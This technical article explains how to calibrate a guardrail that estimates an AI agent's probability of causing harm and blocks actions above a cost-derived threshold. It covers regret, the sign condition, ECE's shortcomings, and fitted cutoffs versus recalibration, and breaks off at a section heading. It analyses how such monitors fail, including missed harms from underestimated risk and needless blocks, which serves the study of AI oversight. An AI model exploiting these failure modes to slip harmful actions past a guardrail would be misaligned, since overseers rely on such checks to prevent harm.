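# Which calibration a guardrail needs when it blocks actions above a threshold of estimated harm

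## How a guardrail blocks by threshold, and what calibration means

In AI safety, a guardrail is a component that inspects each action an AI system proposes, such as an answer to a user, a shell command, a payment or an email, and either allows or blocks it. Some guardrails estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate reaches a set threshold. Such a guardrail can err by blocking actions that were safe enough to allow or by allowing actions that were too dangerous. How often it makes each error depends largely on its calibration, which is how closely its estimated probabilities match the frequency of harm.

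Designers define a harm as an event that either happens or does not, such as a command destroying data the user has not backed up. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions) proposes an action, the guardrail processes the action and its context and returns a score s, its estimated probability that the action causes the defined harm. The guardrail allows the action if s is below a threshold t and otherwise blocks it. If the action is blocked, the agent has to try something else, wait for a person or do nothing.

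*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a guardrail as one use of Scientist AI, a system that learns to explain and predict the world and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the rule, which blocks an output when the predicted risk of releasing it exceeds the risk of withholding it by too much. Much the same questions about calibration apply to any model that puts a probability on harm, including the adapted language models that the 2025 paper suggests as a stopgap.

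If a guardrail returns only "harmful" or "harmless", the label already contains a decision about how much risk to accept. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard classifiers, built to be right as often as possible, in effect use a probability threshold of 0.5. That threshold is far too high for serious harms. In a toy case from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing an answer about how to make a deadly toxin. "Harmless" is the likelier label, but the system withholds the answer because 30% is "much too high" for a harm of that kind. If the guardrail returns a probability, the people who run the system can choose the acceptable risk and change it later without retraining anything.

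### Where the threshold comes from

How well a guardrail prevents harm depends a good deal on its threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and his co-authors tested guardrails in small simulated environments. With one of them, no agents died when the threshold was low, but agents died often when it was higher. A threshold of zero would block every action, though, so the lowest threshold isn't always best. The right level depends on how bad it is to allow a harmful action compared with blocking a safe one.

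In the simplest model, a harm counts as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of t, whatever the blocked action would have done. If an action's true probability of causing harm is p, allowing it loses p on average and blocking it loses t. Blocking is therefore at least as good as allowing exactly when p ≥ t, so the right threshold is the loss from a block as a fraction of the loss from a harm.

People more often think in terms of mistakes. Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs L, that blocking a safe one costs c, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing then costs pL on average and blocking costs (1 − p)c. Blocking is at least as good when

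pL ≥ (1 − p)c, which rearranges to p ≥ c/(c + L).

The threshold is therefore t = c/(c + L). With L = 99 and c = 1, it is 1/100, or 0.01. If an action has a 2% chance of harm, the expected loss is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 from allowing it and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 from blocking it. The guardrail should block it, even though 49 out of 50 such actions would be safe. At a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is about 0.5 from allowing the action and about 1 from blocking it, so the guardrail should allow it. At exactly 1%, the expected loss is 0.99 either way.

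These two accountings differ only in that the first counts a loss for blocking a harmful action. They still give the same threshold, provided L is the *extra* loss from allowing a harmful action instead of blocking it. If every block has a loss of 1 and every harm a loss of 100, the first accounting gives t = 1/100. In the second, L is 100 − 1 = 99, so t is again 1/100. Using L = 100 would give 1/101, which hardly matters here, but if a block has a loss of 1 and a harm a loss of 2, the same mistake moves the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3.

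Elkan warns about a related mistake, measuring costs from different baselines, using the example of a public dataset of German bank customers. Its cost table charges 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and nothing for the other two outcomes. In money, a bank that refuses one good and one bad customer and lends to one of each ends up 8 units worse off than a bank with four repaid loans, but the gap in the table is only 6. The threshold for refusing a loan is a 1/6 probability of default under either accounting, and comparisons between two policies applied to the same customers are also unaffected. The error only distorts comparisons of totals between different groups of customers. Either accounting therefore works for deciding what a guardrail should block, or for comparing two ways of blocking on the same stream of actions.

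Each pairing of a decision with an outcome has a cost, which gives four costs, but Elkan shows that the decision depends only on a single number computed from them, the threshold. The threshold is the same for every action only if the ratio of L to c is the same for every action, and often it isn't. Elkan gives the example of a bank that screens card payments. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $5,000 payment once it reaches about 2.3%.

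The same problem is more severe for an agent with access to a company's computers. Suppose blocking a safe action has a loss of 1, while allowing a harmful one has a loss of 9 if it deletes a scratch file and 9,999 if it deletes a customer database. The thresholds are then 0.1 and 0.0001. A guardrail with a single threshold of 0.01 would block a command with a 5% chance of deleting the scratch file, which it should allow. It would also allow a command with a 0.5% chance of deleting the database, which is fifty times the threshold for blocking it. Varying thresholds need their own guarantees, but a single threshold t is enough when there is one kind of harm and one ratio of losses.

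The derivation also assumes that blocking is safe. Bengio and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2026 rule, and say the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding output is itself dangerous. For example, an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. In the cost table, a dangerous block reduces the benefit of blocking, which raises the threshold. Bengio and colleagues add that agents need a conservative default action.

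A guardrail with threshold t can make two kinds of error. Overcaution is blocking actions whose true harm probability is below t. Missed harm is harm from allowed actions whose true harm probability is above t. Harm from an allowed action below the threshold counts as neither, since the relative losses from blocking and from harm imply that the operator should accept that risk. Keeping both errors small at once is hard. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists among the open problems how to avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

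### The calibration curve

The threshold applies to true probabilities of harm, but the guardrail has only its scores. The calibration curve c(s) connects the two. It is the fraction of actions with score s that would cause harm if they went ahead. (Without an argument, c is the cost.) A guardrail has full calibration if c(s) = s at every score it gives. For example, 2% of the actions it scores at 0.02 would cause harm, as would 30% of those it scores at 0.3.

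The most common measure of a guardrail's miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the distance between c(s) and s, averaged over actions. Suppose a guardrail gives each of 10,000 actions one of three scores.

| Score s | Actions | Harms if all went ahead | c(s) | Distance between c(s) and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,000 | 18 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 0.02 | 0 |
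| 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Its ECE is only 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0019, even though the actions in the top row are twice as dangerous as their score indicates. ECE measures absolute differences in probability, so an error by a factor of two near zero adds very little to it, and many harms worth blocking have probabilities in that range.

Published ECE figures can also be misleading. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that the usual version uses only the probability of the more likely outcome. For a guardrail, this groups actions scored 0.3 (harmless with probability 0.7) with actions scored 0.7 (harmful with probability 0.7). Suppose the two sets are the same size, and harm follows 40% of the first and 80% of the second. The outcome scored as more likely then occurs 70% of the time overall, so this ECE is zero,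 although both scores are too low by 0.1.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins and compare the average score with the average outcome in each bin. Simeone notes that the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. Wide bins hide errors, while narrow ones hold too few cases to average out the noise.

### Calibrated and useless

A fully calibrated guardrail can still fail to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. In the table, 56 of the 10,000 actions would cause harm, a base rate of 0.0056. A second guardrail that gives every action a score of 0.0056 is fully calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because its score equals the fraction of actions that would cause harm. With t = 0.01, it allows every action, including the 56 harmful ones.

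With L = 99 and c = 1, letting all 56 harms through gives a loss of 56 × 99 = 5,544. The guardrail in the table is miscalibrated at two of its three scores and has the worse ECE, but its loss is about half as large. It blocks the 1,000 actions scored 0.02 and 0.3, of which 962 are safe, and lets 18 harms through, so its loss is 962 + 18 × 99 = 2,744.

Simeone uses the same two extremes to separate calibration from accuracy. A predictor that assigns each case its true probability is calibrated, and so is one that assigns every case the base rate. Many calibrated guardrails lie between these extremes. Pooling the actions from two of a calibrated guardrail's scores, and giving them all the frequency of harm in the pooled group, produces another calibrated guardrail that distinguishes less finely between actions.

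The name for the missing quality in Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, is refinement, which measures how much the score reveals about the outcome. Familiar measures of forecast quality split into a calibration part and a refinement part. For squared error, with y equal to 1 if harm follows and 0 if not, and bars for averages over actions, the split is

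average of (y − s)² = average of (c(s) − s)² + average of c(s)(1 − c(s)).

The first term on the right is zero under full calibration. The second is small when the scores sort actions into groups that are nearly all safe or nearly all harmful. The terms are 0 and about 0.0056 for the base-rate guardrail, and about 0.0001 and 0.0052 for the guardrail in the table. This guardrail has the lower total because its refinement term is lower by more than its calibration term is higher.

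### Why full calibration is enough for the rule

Calibration also ensures that the blocking rule makes the best use of whatever information the scores carry. A policy based only on the score has to treat all actions with the same score s alike. If a harm counts as a loss of 1 and a block as a loss of t, the average loss per action is c(s), the fraction that cause harm, when these actions are allowed, and t when they are blocked. Choosing between the two at random only averages these losses. Blocking is therefore at least as good as allowing when c(s) ≥ t. Under full calibration c(s) equals s, so this condition becomes s ≥ t, which is the rule the guardrail already follows. This holds at every score, so no other policy based on the score alone has a lower average loss.

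The argument holds for any threshold t. If a guardrail is fully calibrated, neither an operator with a threshold of 0.01 nor one with a threshold of 0.2 could do better by reinterpreting its scores. Simeone proves the general result for any set of actions and any utility. Verma and colleagues stress the practical consequence that the people who build a predictor need not know its users' utilities.

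The guarantee holds only on average over actions with the same score. Suppose that half of the 900 actions scored 0.02 have a 4% chance of harm and the other half have none. Blocking all 900 is still the best choice given only the score, but 450 of those blocks are overcaution. More calibration would not prevent them, because the score is already right on average. To avoid them, the guardrail would have to tell the two groups apart.

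Full calibration is also demanding, because it requires c(s) = s at every score the guardrail gives, even scores so far from the threshold that a sizeable error could not change a decision. The guardrail in the table is wrong by a factor of two at its lowest score and by a factor of 1.5 at its highest. Yet if its scores were corrected to 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2, it would still block the same 1,000 actions at t = 0.01. How much less than full calibration would be enough, and at which scores does the guardrail still need to be calibrated?

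## Which errors in the estimate change the decision, and what they cost

The blocking rule checks only whether a score reaches the threshold, so an error in the score matters only if it puts the score on the wrong side. How bad a wrong decision is then depends on how far the true frequency of harm is from the threshold.

### The regret at a single score

For actions with the same score s, allowing loses c(s) per action on average and blocking loses t, as before. The guardrail decides using s, without access to c(s). Its regret is the extra loss per action compared with the best use of the score, which is to make whichever choice has the lower average loss.

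If s and c(s) are both below t, the guardrail allows the actions, which is the cheaper choice. If both are at or above t, it blocks them, and no other choice is cheaper. Regret is zero either way. If s is below t but c(s) is above it, the guardrail allows actions it should block. It loses c(s) where it could have lost t, so the regret is c(s) − t. If s is at or above t but c(s) is below it, the guardrail blocks actions it should allow, and the regret is t − c(s). In one line,

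regret at s = |c(s) − t| if s and c(s) lie on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of t = 0.01 and a true rate of 0.05, scores of 0.009 and 0.0001 have the same regret, 0.04 per action. The lower score is the worse estimate, but the guardrail allows the same actions with either one.

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, give a short proof of this identity for a single case with a known probability, and credit the result to a 2005 manuscript by Buja, Stuetzle and Shen. The version for the calibration curve comes from Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Their formula allows any loss for each of the four outcomes, so it includes a scale factor. If allowing a harmful action has loss L and blocking a safe one has loss c, the factor is L + c. With L = 99 and c = 1, the regret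 of 0.04 harms becomes 4, measured in needless blocks.

In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide whether a simulated robot arm should push a cube past an object it must not touch. The model assigns a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards, and the robot pushes only if the hazards' total probability is at or below a threshold. The researchers simulated every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they know how often each outcome occurs.

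After training that had distorted its probabilities, the model estimated a 36.7% chance of a hazard for one push, but the true chance was 20%. With a threshold of 23%, the robot refuses a push it should make. The estimate is 16.7 percentage points too high, but if a refusal is 0.23 times as bad as a hazard, the regret is only 0.23 − 0.20 = 0.03 of a hazard.

### How large an error has to be

When s and c(s) lie on opposite sides of t, the threshold is somewhere between them. The calibration error then splits into two parts:

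|c(s) − s| = |s − t| + |c(s) − t|.

A calibration error changes the decision only if it goes towards the threshold and is larger than the distance from the score to the threshold. The regret is then the error minus that distance. Otherwise, the error causes no regret.

Averaging over all actions shows that the guardrail's regret per action is at most its ECE. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) uses the same step for individual probabilities. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Sharma developed the mathematics with help from ChatGPT, but this step is easy to check by hand.

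The bound can't be tightened using the ECE alone. Suppose every action has a score of 0.01, the threshold t is 0.01, and none of the actions would cause harm. The guardrail blocks them all, at a regret of 0.01 per action, and its ECE is also 0.01. At this threshold, the ECE must therefore be below 0.01 to rule out as much regret as blocking every action when none is harmful.

Squared error is a less direct guide to regret. Sharma's argument bounds the regret by the square root of the average squared error, but no fixed multiple of the squared error itself bounds it. Suppose the true rate is 0.009, the score is 0.011 and the threshold is 0.01. The regret is 0.001, which is 250 times the squared error of 0.000004. If both gaps from the threshold shrink by half, the regret is 500 times the squared error. The regret may therefore be large enough to matter even when the squared error looks negligible.

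### Four levels of score

An example with t = 0.01 shows how much calibration error and regret can differ. A guardrail assigns each of 100,000 actions one of four scores, and actions with the same score have the same true probability of harm.

| Level | Actions | Score | True rate | Guardrail's decision | Best decision | Contribution to ECE | Regret, in harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | allow | allow | 0 | 0 |
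| B | 6,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | allow | block | 0.00024 | 12 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 | block | allow | 0.00045 | 15 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | block | block | 0.003 | 0 |

The scores in level B are too low by 0.004. They fall 0.002 below the threshold, but the true rate is 0.002 above it, so the guardrail allows actions it should block. This error is called missed harm. The 6,000 actions in the level lead to 72 expected harms, while blocking them would do as much damage as 60. The regret is the difference of 12 harms, or 6,000 × 0.002, because only the half of the error above the threshold counts.

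In level C the guardrail is too cautious. Blocking 3,000 actions is as bad as 30 harms, but allowing them would have caused only 15. In level D the score is too high by 0.3, which is 20 times the error in level C. This error has no effect, because the true rate of 0.2 is also well above the threshold and the guardrail would block the actions anyway.

The ECE is 0.00369, and level D contributes about 81% of it. An engineer who corrected only level D would reduce the ECE to 0.00069 without changing a single decision. Correcting only B and C would remove all 27 harms' worth of regret and leave the ECE at 0.003. (Moving the cutoff can't correct both, because B has the lower score but the higher rate of harm.)

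The bound from the previous argument holds but is loose. For 100,000 actions, an ECE of 0.00369 allows a regret of up to 369 harms, while the actual regret is 27. The bound is almost as large as the 377 harms the actions would cause without the guardrail.

Squared error gives level D even more weight, about 99% of the calibration part, because it weighs every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. Averaging the regret at one score over all those thresholds gives half the squared calibration error, according to a result in Reid and Williamson's paper. The error in level D doesn't matter at all at a threshold of 0.01, though it would matter a great deal at one between 0.2 and 0.5.

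Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same gap between calibration error and regret in real classifiers. They tested six pre-trained models on 14 hate speech detection datasets, at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, they estimated the regret from the identity, using a calibration curve with 15 equally filled bins. They then recalibrated the model by isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and measured how much its decisions improved. The estimated regret closely matched the improvement, with a squared correlation of 0.88. ECE and three other measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with the improvement for all five recalibration methods.

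Their thresholds cover the whole scale, but a guardrail against serious harm has its threshold at the bottom, where bins with equal numbers of actions are coarse. Suppose the scores in the four-level example varied slightly within each level. The top one of 15 bins would then contain all of D and C and nearly half of B, with an average score of 0.087 and a harm rate of 0.037, both above the threshold. The next bin would contain the rest of B and part of A, and its average score and harm rate would both be below the threshold. Anyone comparing only bin averages would conclude that the guardrail had no regret.

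### Is calibration near the threshold enough?

An error can change the decision only if it is larger than the distance from the score to the threshold, so small errors matter only for scores close to the threshold. Large errors can matter for scores farther away, so calibration near the threshold may not be enough. Medical statisticians also emphasize calibration near the threshold in models that predict patients' risks. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* describes net benefit, a measure of how much good a model's treatment decisions do, as sensitive to miscalibration "especially for risks close to the treatment threshold".

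Requiring a guardrail to be "calibrated near the threshold" could mean two things. The window reading requires scores to be accurate within a window around t and requires nothing outside it. The sign condition requires the calibration curve to be on the same side of t as the score, at every score. Only the sign condition prevents calibration errors from changing the guardrail's decisions.

In the example, the window reading fails if level A's true rate rises to 0.03 while its score stays at 0.001, perhaps because the guardrail doesn't recognise a dangerous kind of command that looks routine. A window from 0.005 to 0.02 doesn't show this change, because it contains only the scores of levels B and C, whose true rates are the same as before. Yet the guardrail now allows 90,000 actions that it should block, each with a regret of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The total regret from level A is 1,800 harms,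 150 times as much as from level B.

Better calibration inside the window wouldn't help, because the 1,800 would remain even if the true rates at levels B and C matched their scores exactly. Choosing the window by true rate instead of by score wouldn't help either, because 0.03 is also outside it. The window reading works only if scores far from the threshold have errors too small to reach it, and the requirement doesn't ensure that.

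The guardrail in the changed example is also much worse than blocking everything. Its total loss is equivalent to 2,812 harms, compared with 1,000 for blocking everything. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the equivalent failure in medicine, where a model that systematically underestimates risk can do worse than treating every patient if the treatment threshold is below the overall rate of the disease. In the guardrail example, the overall rate of harm has risen to about 3%, three times the threshold.

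When t is very low, the window's width and scale affect whether a calibration check finds the error. Level A's score is 0.009 from the threshold, closer than level C's, which is 0.01 away. The window from 0.005 to 0.02 still excludes A because it runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold. A window of 0.01 on either side would include every score from 0 to 0.02, and anyone checking calibration there would have found the problem, but only because there is so little room below 0.01. With a threshold of 0.2 and a window from 0.1 to 0.3, actions with a score of 0.05 and a true rate of 0.6 would again be outside the window.

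### The sign condition

The sign condition requires c(s) to be at least t at every score the guardrail blocks and at most t at every score it allows. This follows from the identity. Total regret is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each score, so it is zero only if every term is zero. A term is zero only if no other decision at that score would do better. For a single known threshold, the sign condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for the guardrail to make the best use of its scores.

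This requirement is much less demanding than full calibration at most scores. With t = 0.01, the true rate can be up to ten times a score of 0.001 or as little as one-fiftieth of a score of 0.5, but it can be at most 1.25 times a score of 0.008. The window reading is partly right, because the requirement is strictest near the threshold, but it applies at every score.

A model can be useful at low thresholds even if it overestimates high risks. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts large coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease. After the researchers corrected the model's overall level of risk, its predictions agreed well with outcomes up to about 10% but were too high above that. Acting on the model was still better than treating every patient or none at thresholds from 1% to 28%. The comparison doesn't include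 a fully recalibrated version of the model, so it doesn't measure the regret.

The condition has to hold at each score, and averages over larger groups can hide violations. In the original four-level example, about 5.4% of the blocked actions and about 0.17% of the allowed ones would cause harm. Both averages are on the correct side of 1%, so the guardrail's loss of 202 is lower than the 377 from allowing everything and the 1,000 from blocking everything, but it is 27 more than the lowest loss achievable with the same scores. Similarly, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that researchers should check a medical model's calibration even when it beats both treating everyone and treating no one, because recalibration could still improve it substantially.

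The sign condition also depends on the threshold. If the operator of the four-level guardrail changed t from 0.01 to 0.3, level D would have a score above the threshold and a true rate below it, and its regret would be 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that only a fully calibrated score has zero regret at every threshold. If s and c(s) differ, a threshold halfway between them gives the wrong decision, with a regret of half the calibration error. The sign condition is therefore enough only for an operator who knows the threshold and does not change it.

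### Where errors are cheap and where they are dangerous

For a threshold of 0.01, the identity gives the following costs per action.

| | True rate below 0.01 | True rate above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Score below 0.01** | Correctly allowed; errors cost nothing | Missed harm; costs c(s) − 0.01, up to 0.99 |
| **Score at or above 0.01** | Overcaution; costs 0.01 − c(s), up to 0.01 | Correctly blocked; errors cost nothing |

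Wrongly blocking an action causes a loss of at most t, because the action's true harm can't be below zero. Wrongly allowing one can cause a loss of up to 1 − t, which at this threshold is 99 times as much. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) discusses the same imbalance with a medical threshold of 0.05 and a patient whose predicted risk is 0.04. Leaving the patient untreated is still the right choice if the prediction is too high, but if it is too low, the patient may miss a treatment whose benefit to someone who needs it is 19 times the loss to someone who doesn't.

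Near the threshold, even small errors lead to many wrong decisions, but the regret from each is small. Suppose that 6,000 actions have scores spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.015, and that the true rate is always 0.002 higher than the score. The guardrail wrongly allows the 1,200 actions with scores between 0.008 and 0.01. Their average regret is only 0.001, so the total is 1.2 harms. Doubling the errors doubles both the number of wrong decisions and their average regret, so the total rises to 4.8. As long as the scores are evenly spread, halving small errors reduces the total regret to a quarter.

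This no longer holds when many actions share a score. If all 6,000 had a score of 0.009 and a true rate of 0.011, the guardrail would wrongly allow every one of them, for a loss of 6 harms. The error is still 0.002, but the loss is five times as high as when the scores were spread out. If a guardrail gives only a few different scores, any score just below the threshold needs particular care.

The dangerous errors are large underestimates at scores well below the threshold. Allowing one action with a score of 0.001 and a true probability of 0.5 has a regret of 0.49. This is the same total regret as blocking 49 completely safe actions, or allowing 490 actions with a true probability of 0.011. The lowest scores may also cover most of what an agent does, as level A does in the example, so an error there can affect very many actions.

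Overestimates are harmless if the true rate is above the threshold, as in level D, or if the score stays below it. They are harmful when they move an action from below the threshold to above it. The loss from each such error is small when t is low, but the maximum loss rises with t. Rothblum and Yona cite a study of British patients in which the Framingham score, a widely used estimate of cardiovascular risk, was too high for both men and women. At treatment thresholds of about 20% and above, using the score did more harm than a policy of treating everyone or no one.

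The identity compares the guardrail only with the best use of the same scores, so it doesn't count losses from dangerous actions that those scores fail to separate from safe ones. Suppose that 900 of the 90,000 actions in level A have a 50% chance of harm and the rest have a 0.1% chance. The level's true rate is then about 0.006, which is below the threshold. The sign condition holds and the regret is zero, because blocking all 90,000 would be worse than allowing them. A guardrail that could identify the 900 would block only those and save 900 × 0.49 = 441 harms.

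Perez-Lebel and colleagues count the regret caused by grouping loss as a separate part of the total regret. Grouping loss is the loss from giving one score to actions whose true probabilities differ. They show that it causes the most regret when the group's true rate is close to the threshold. Miscalibration causes very little regret there, but the group is likely to contain some actions that should be blocked and others that should be allowed.

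In a robot experiment, Shi and colleagues measured how overestimating hazards affects decisions. They trained their model further on comparisons, each stating which of two descriptions was closer to what had happened. This training rewards a model for ranking the closer description higher but doesn't teach it how often outcomes occur, and the model began to overestimate hazards. With the threshold kept at 0.23, the share of cases in which the robot wrongly refused to push rose from 1.7% to about 13%, while the share in which it wrongly went ahead fell from 3.7% to zero. The average value per decision fell from 0.132 to 0.103, counting a success as 1 and a hazard as −3.

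Whether the overestimates did harm on balance depended on the penalties. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same feedback, using a method that accounted for how the judge made its choices and left the probabilities almost undistorted. When the penalty for a hazard was 9 instead of 3, the distorted model did better than the comparison model by 0.05 to 0.06 per decision, because the comparison model wrongly went ahead in just over 7% of cases. Both did worse than the original model, however, and with more feedback the distorted model no longer consistently beat the comparison model.

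Another version of the experiment shows that a large error can have little effect on the value of decisions. Some of the misplaced probability had gone to physically impossible hazards, such as the cube dropping below the table while ending up on top of it. When the researchers removed the impossible outcomes and retrained the models, the distorted model still put about 29 percentage points more probability than the comparison model on outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. But its error in the total probability of a hazard was only 0.76 points larger, and its average value per decision was only 0.006 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance variation between training runs.

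These results come from one model on one simulated task, with a threshold far higher than a guardrail against serious harm would use. They include no case in which training made the model underestimate hazards, which is the more dangerous error. In the version with the impossible outcomes, the pushes were still in roughly the right order of risk despite the distortion, and raising the cutoff from 0.23 to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss.

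## Fitting the blocking cutoff to data instead of calibrating

Under the sign condition, scores only need to fall on the correct side of the operator's threshold, t. If there is one known threshold, an engineer could therefore leave the scores alone and change the cutoff, the score at which the guardrail starts to block. So far the cutoff has equaled t because the guardrail used its scores as if they were calibrated. On this view, a guardrail needs scores that rank actions correctly by risk and enough data to place the cutoff, but it doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

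### When a cutoff and recalibration give the same decisions

Suppose a guardrail's scores are all five times too high, so that c(s) = s/5, and the threshold t is 0.01. The true rate of harm is 0.01 at a score of 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.05, the guardrail allows an action scored 0.03, which has a true rate of 0.006, and blocks one scored 0.06, which has a true rate of 0.012. Recalibration, which replaces each score with an estimate of c(s), would change these scores to 0.006 and 0.012, and comparing them with t would give the same decisions.

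Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove the general result that if the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, the right cutoff is c⁻¹(t), the score at which the curve equals t or jumps past it. The curve stays at or above t from there up, so the guardrail should block every action with that score or higher. With this cutoff, miscalibration causes no regret, however far the scores are from the true rates.

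Adjusting the cutoff instead of calibrating doesn't save any data, because both methods require an estimate of the calibration curve, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out. An engineer could instead try every cutoff on a sample of actions with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest total loss, but this takes the same kind of sample.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, give an example in which which of two models is better depends on how the cutoff is set. Model A ranks cases better, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random pair of cases from the two classes correctly) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for model B. But A's probabilities are worse, with a squared error of 0.33 against B's 0.24. When the cutoff is the threshold implied by the costs, A's average loss over all thresholds is 0.328 and B's is 0.231. When the cutoff depends only on rank,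 so that the share of cases predicted positive matches the cost ratio, A's loss falls to 0.188 and B's rises to 0.248. That rule wouldn't suit a guardrail, because the share of actions worth blocking depends on how many are dangerous. But the example shows how much a different cutoff can help a model that ranks well but has poor probabilities.

### When recalibration is worth doing

In their hate speech experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared nine ways of improving a trained model's decisions. Five only recalibrate the scores. The other four, which include retraining the model's last layer, can also use the text to separate cases that share a score. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods and was at least ten times faster. Retraining and stacking (training a second model on the inputs and the first model's scores) improved decisions further,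 but one form of stacking took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

These results partly support fitting a cutoff instead of calibrating. Isotonic regression, the best recalibration method in the comparison, fits a curve that never falls, so applying t to its output is the same as applying a single cutoff to the original scores. At any one threshold, a fitted cutoff could therefore have made the same decisions.

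The regret estimated from the calibration curve predicted the gain from recalibration, so an engineer can calculate it at the guardrail's threshold to decide whether a correction is worthwhile. Neither recalibration nor a fitted cutoff can recover losses from actions that share a score but differ in risk. In the experiments, the estimated regret from miscalibration had a squared correlation of 0.6 with the gain from further training. Adding an estimate of the loss from shared scores raised this to 0.83 for retraining the last layer. Calibration error, squared error and AUC each had a squared correlation of 0.2 or less with the gain.

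### What a single cutoff cannot do

If the calibration curve rises above t and then falls below it again, no single cutoff puts every score on the correct side. This happens in the four-level example, where level C has a higher score than B but a lower true rate (0.005 versus 0.012). The best cutoff blocks only D, and allowing B gives it a regret of 12 harms. Recalibrating each level to its true rate would reduce the regret to zero.

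The recalibration method matters, though. Isotonic regression can't give C a lower rate than B, so it pools them. Together they have 87 harms in 9,000 actions, a rate of about 0.0097, just below the threshold. The guardrail then allows both levels and has a regret of 12, the same as with the best cutoff. To do better, an engineer needs a method that can fit a falling curve, such as estimating the rate separately in each bin of scores. But separate estimates can be unreliable in small samples. In a sample of 500 actions from each level, the expected number of harms is 6 in B and 2.5 in C, and chance would sometimes reverse their order.

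A fitted cutoff also works only for the value of t used to fit it. Suppose the operator of the four-level guardrail decides that harm is worse than previously thought and lowers t from 0.01 to 0.004. The guardrail should now block B, C and D. If it keeps the old cutoff, the regret is 6,000 × 0.008 + 3,000 × 0.001 = 51 harms. The operator has to fit a new cutoff to the data, whereas with recalibrated scores they would only have to change t. If t differs between actions, as with the scratch file and the customer database, the guardrail needs a separate cutoff for each value of t.

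An operator also can't learn from the cutoff how large the risk is. With fully calibrated scores, the operator can add up the scores of the allowed actions to get the expected number of harms. If the scores are five times too high, so is this total, even when the cutoff is in the right place. A person reviewing a blocked action would see a risk of 6% when the true risk was 1.2%.

Replacing the model changes the cutoff too. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for a gate that decides when an assistant should offer a hint. The cutoff that kept false alarms to 2% varied by more than a factor of three across the models. Using another model's cutoff reduced a model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by as much as 28 points. The gate that ranked cases best also had the worst calibration, so the paper recommends choosing a model by its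 calibration if the system will later adjust its own threshold.

### An inherited cutoff and a refitted one

Refitting the cutoff can also show whether a model has lost calibration or ranking. If it has lost only calibration, its scores have moved but are still in the right order, and a new cutoff restores the decisions. No cutoff can fully repair a loss of ranking, because the order itself has changed.

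Shi and colleagues used this test on the robot model whose hazard estimates rose after training on comparisons. They had chosen the cutoff of 0.23 to suit the model as it was before that training, using three families of layouts set aside from the rest. After each of two training runs, they refitted the cutoff on the same layouts, and the average value per decision recovered to 0.134 and 0.131, about the same as before the training. Nearly all the damage to these decisions therefore came from a loss of calibration.

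Refitting the cutoff didn't always help. The comparison model, whose probabilities were almost undistorted, had an average value of 0.134 in both runs with the inherited cutoff, but 0.127 in one run and 0.133 in the other after refitting. Three families of layouts may have been too few to place the cutoff reliably, in which case keeping the inherited one was safer.

Refitting the cutoff also requires the true frequency of hazards, which training on comparisons was meant to avoid having to collect. And a new cutoff fixes only decisions that use one. When the robot had to choose the most valuable of several pushes, or none, the distorted model's regret was 0.047 and 0.059 higher than the comparison model's in the two runs. Training had distorted the model's estimates for some pushes more than others, so comparisons between them were unreliable. An agent that used a guardrail's scores to pick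 the safest of several plans could have the same problem.

### Deriving the cutoff from costs or fitting it

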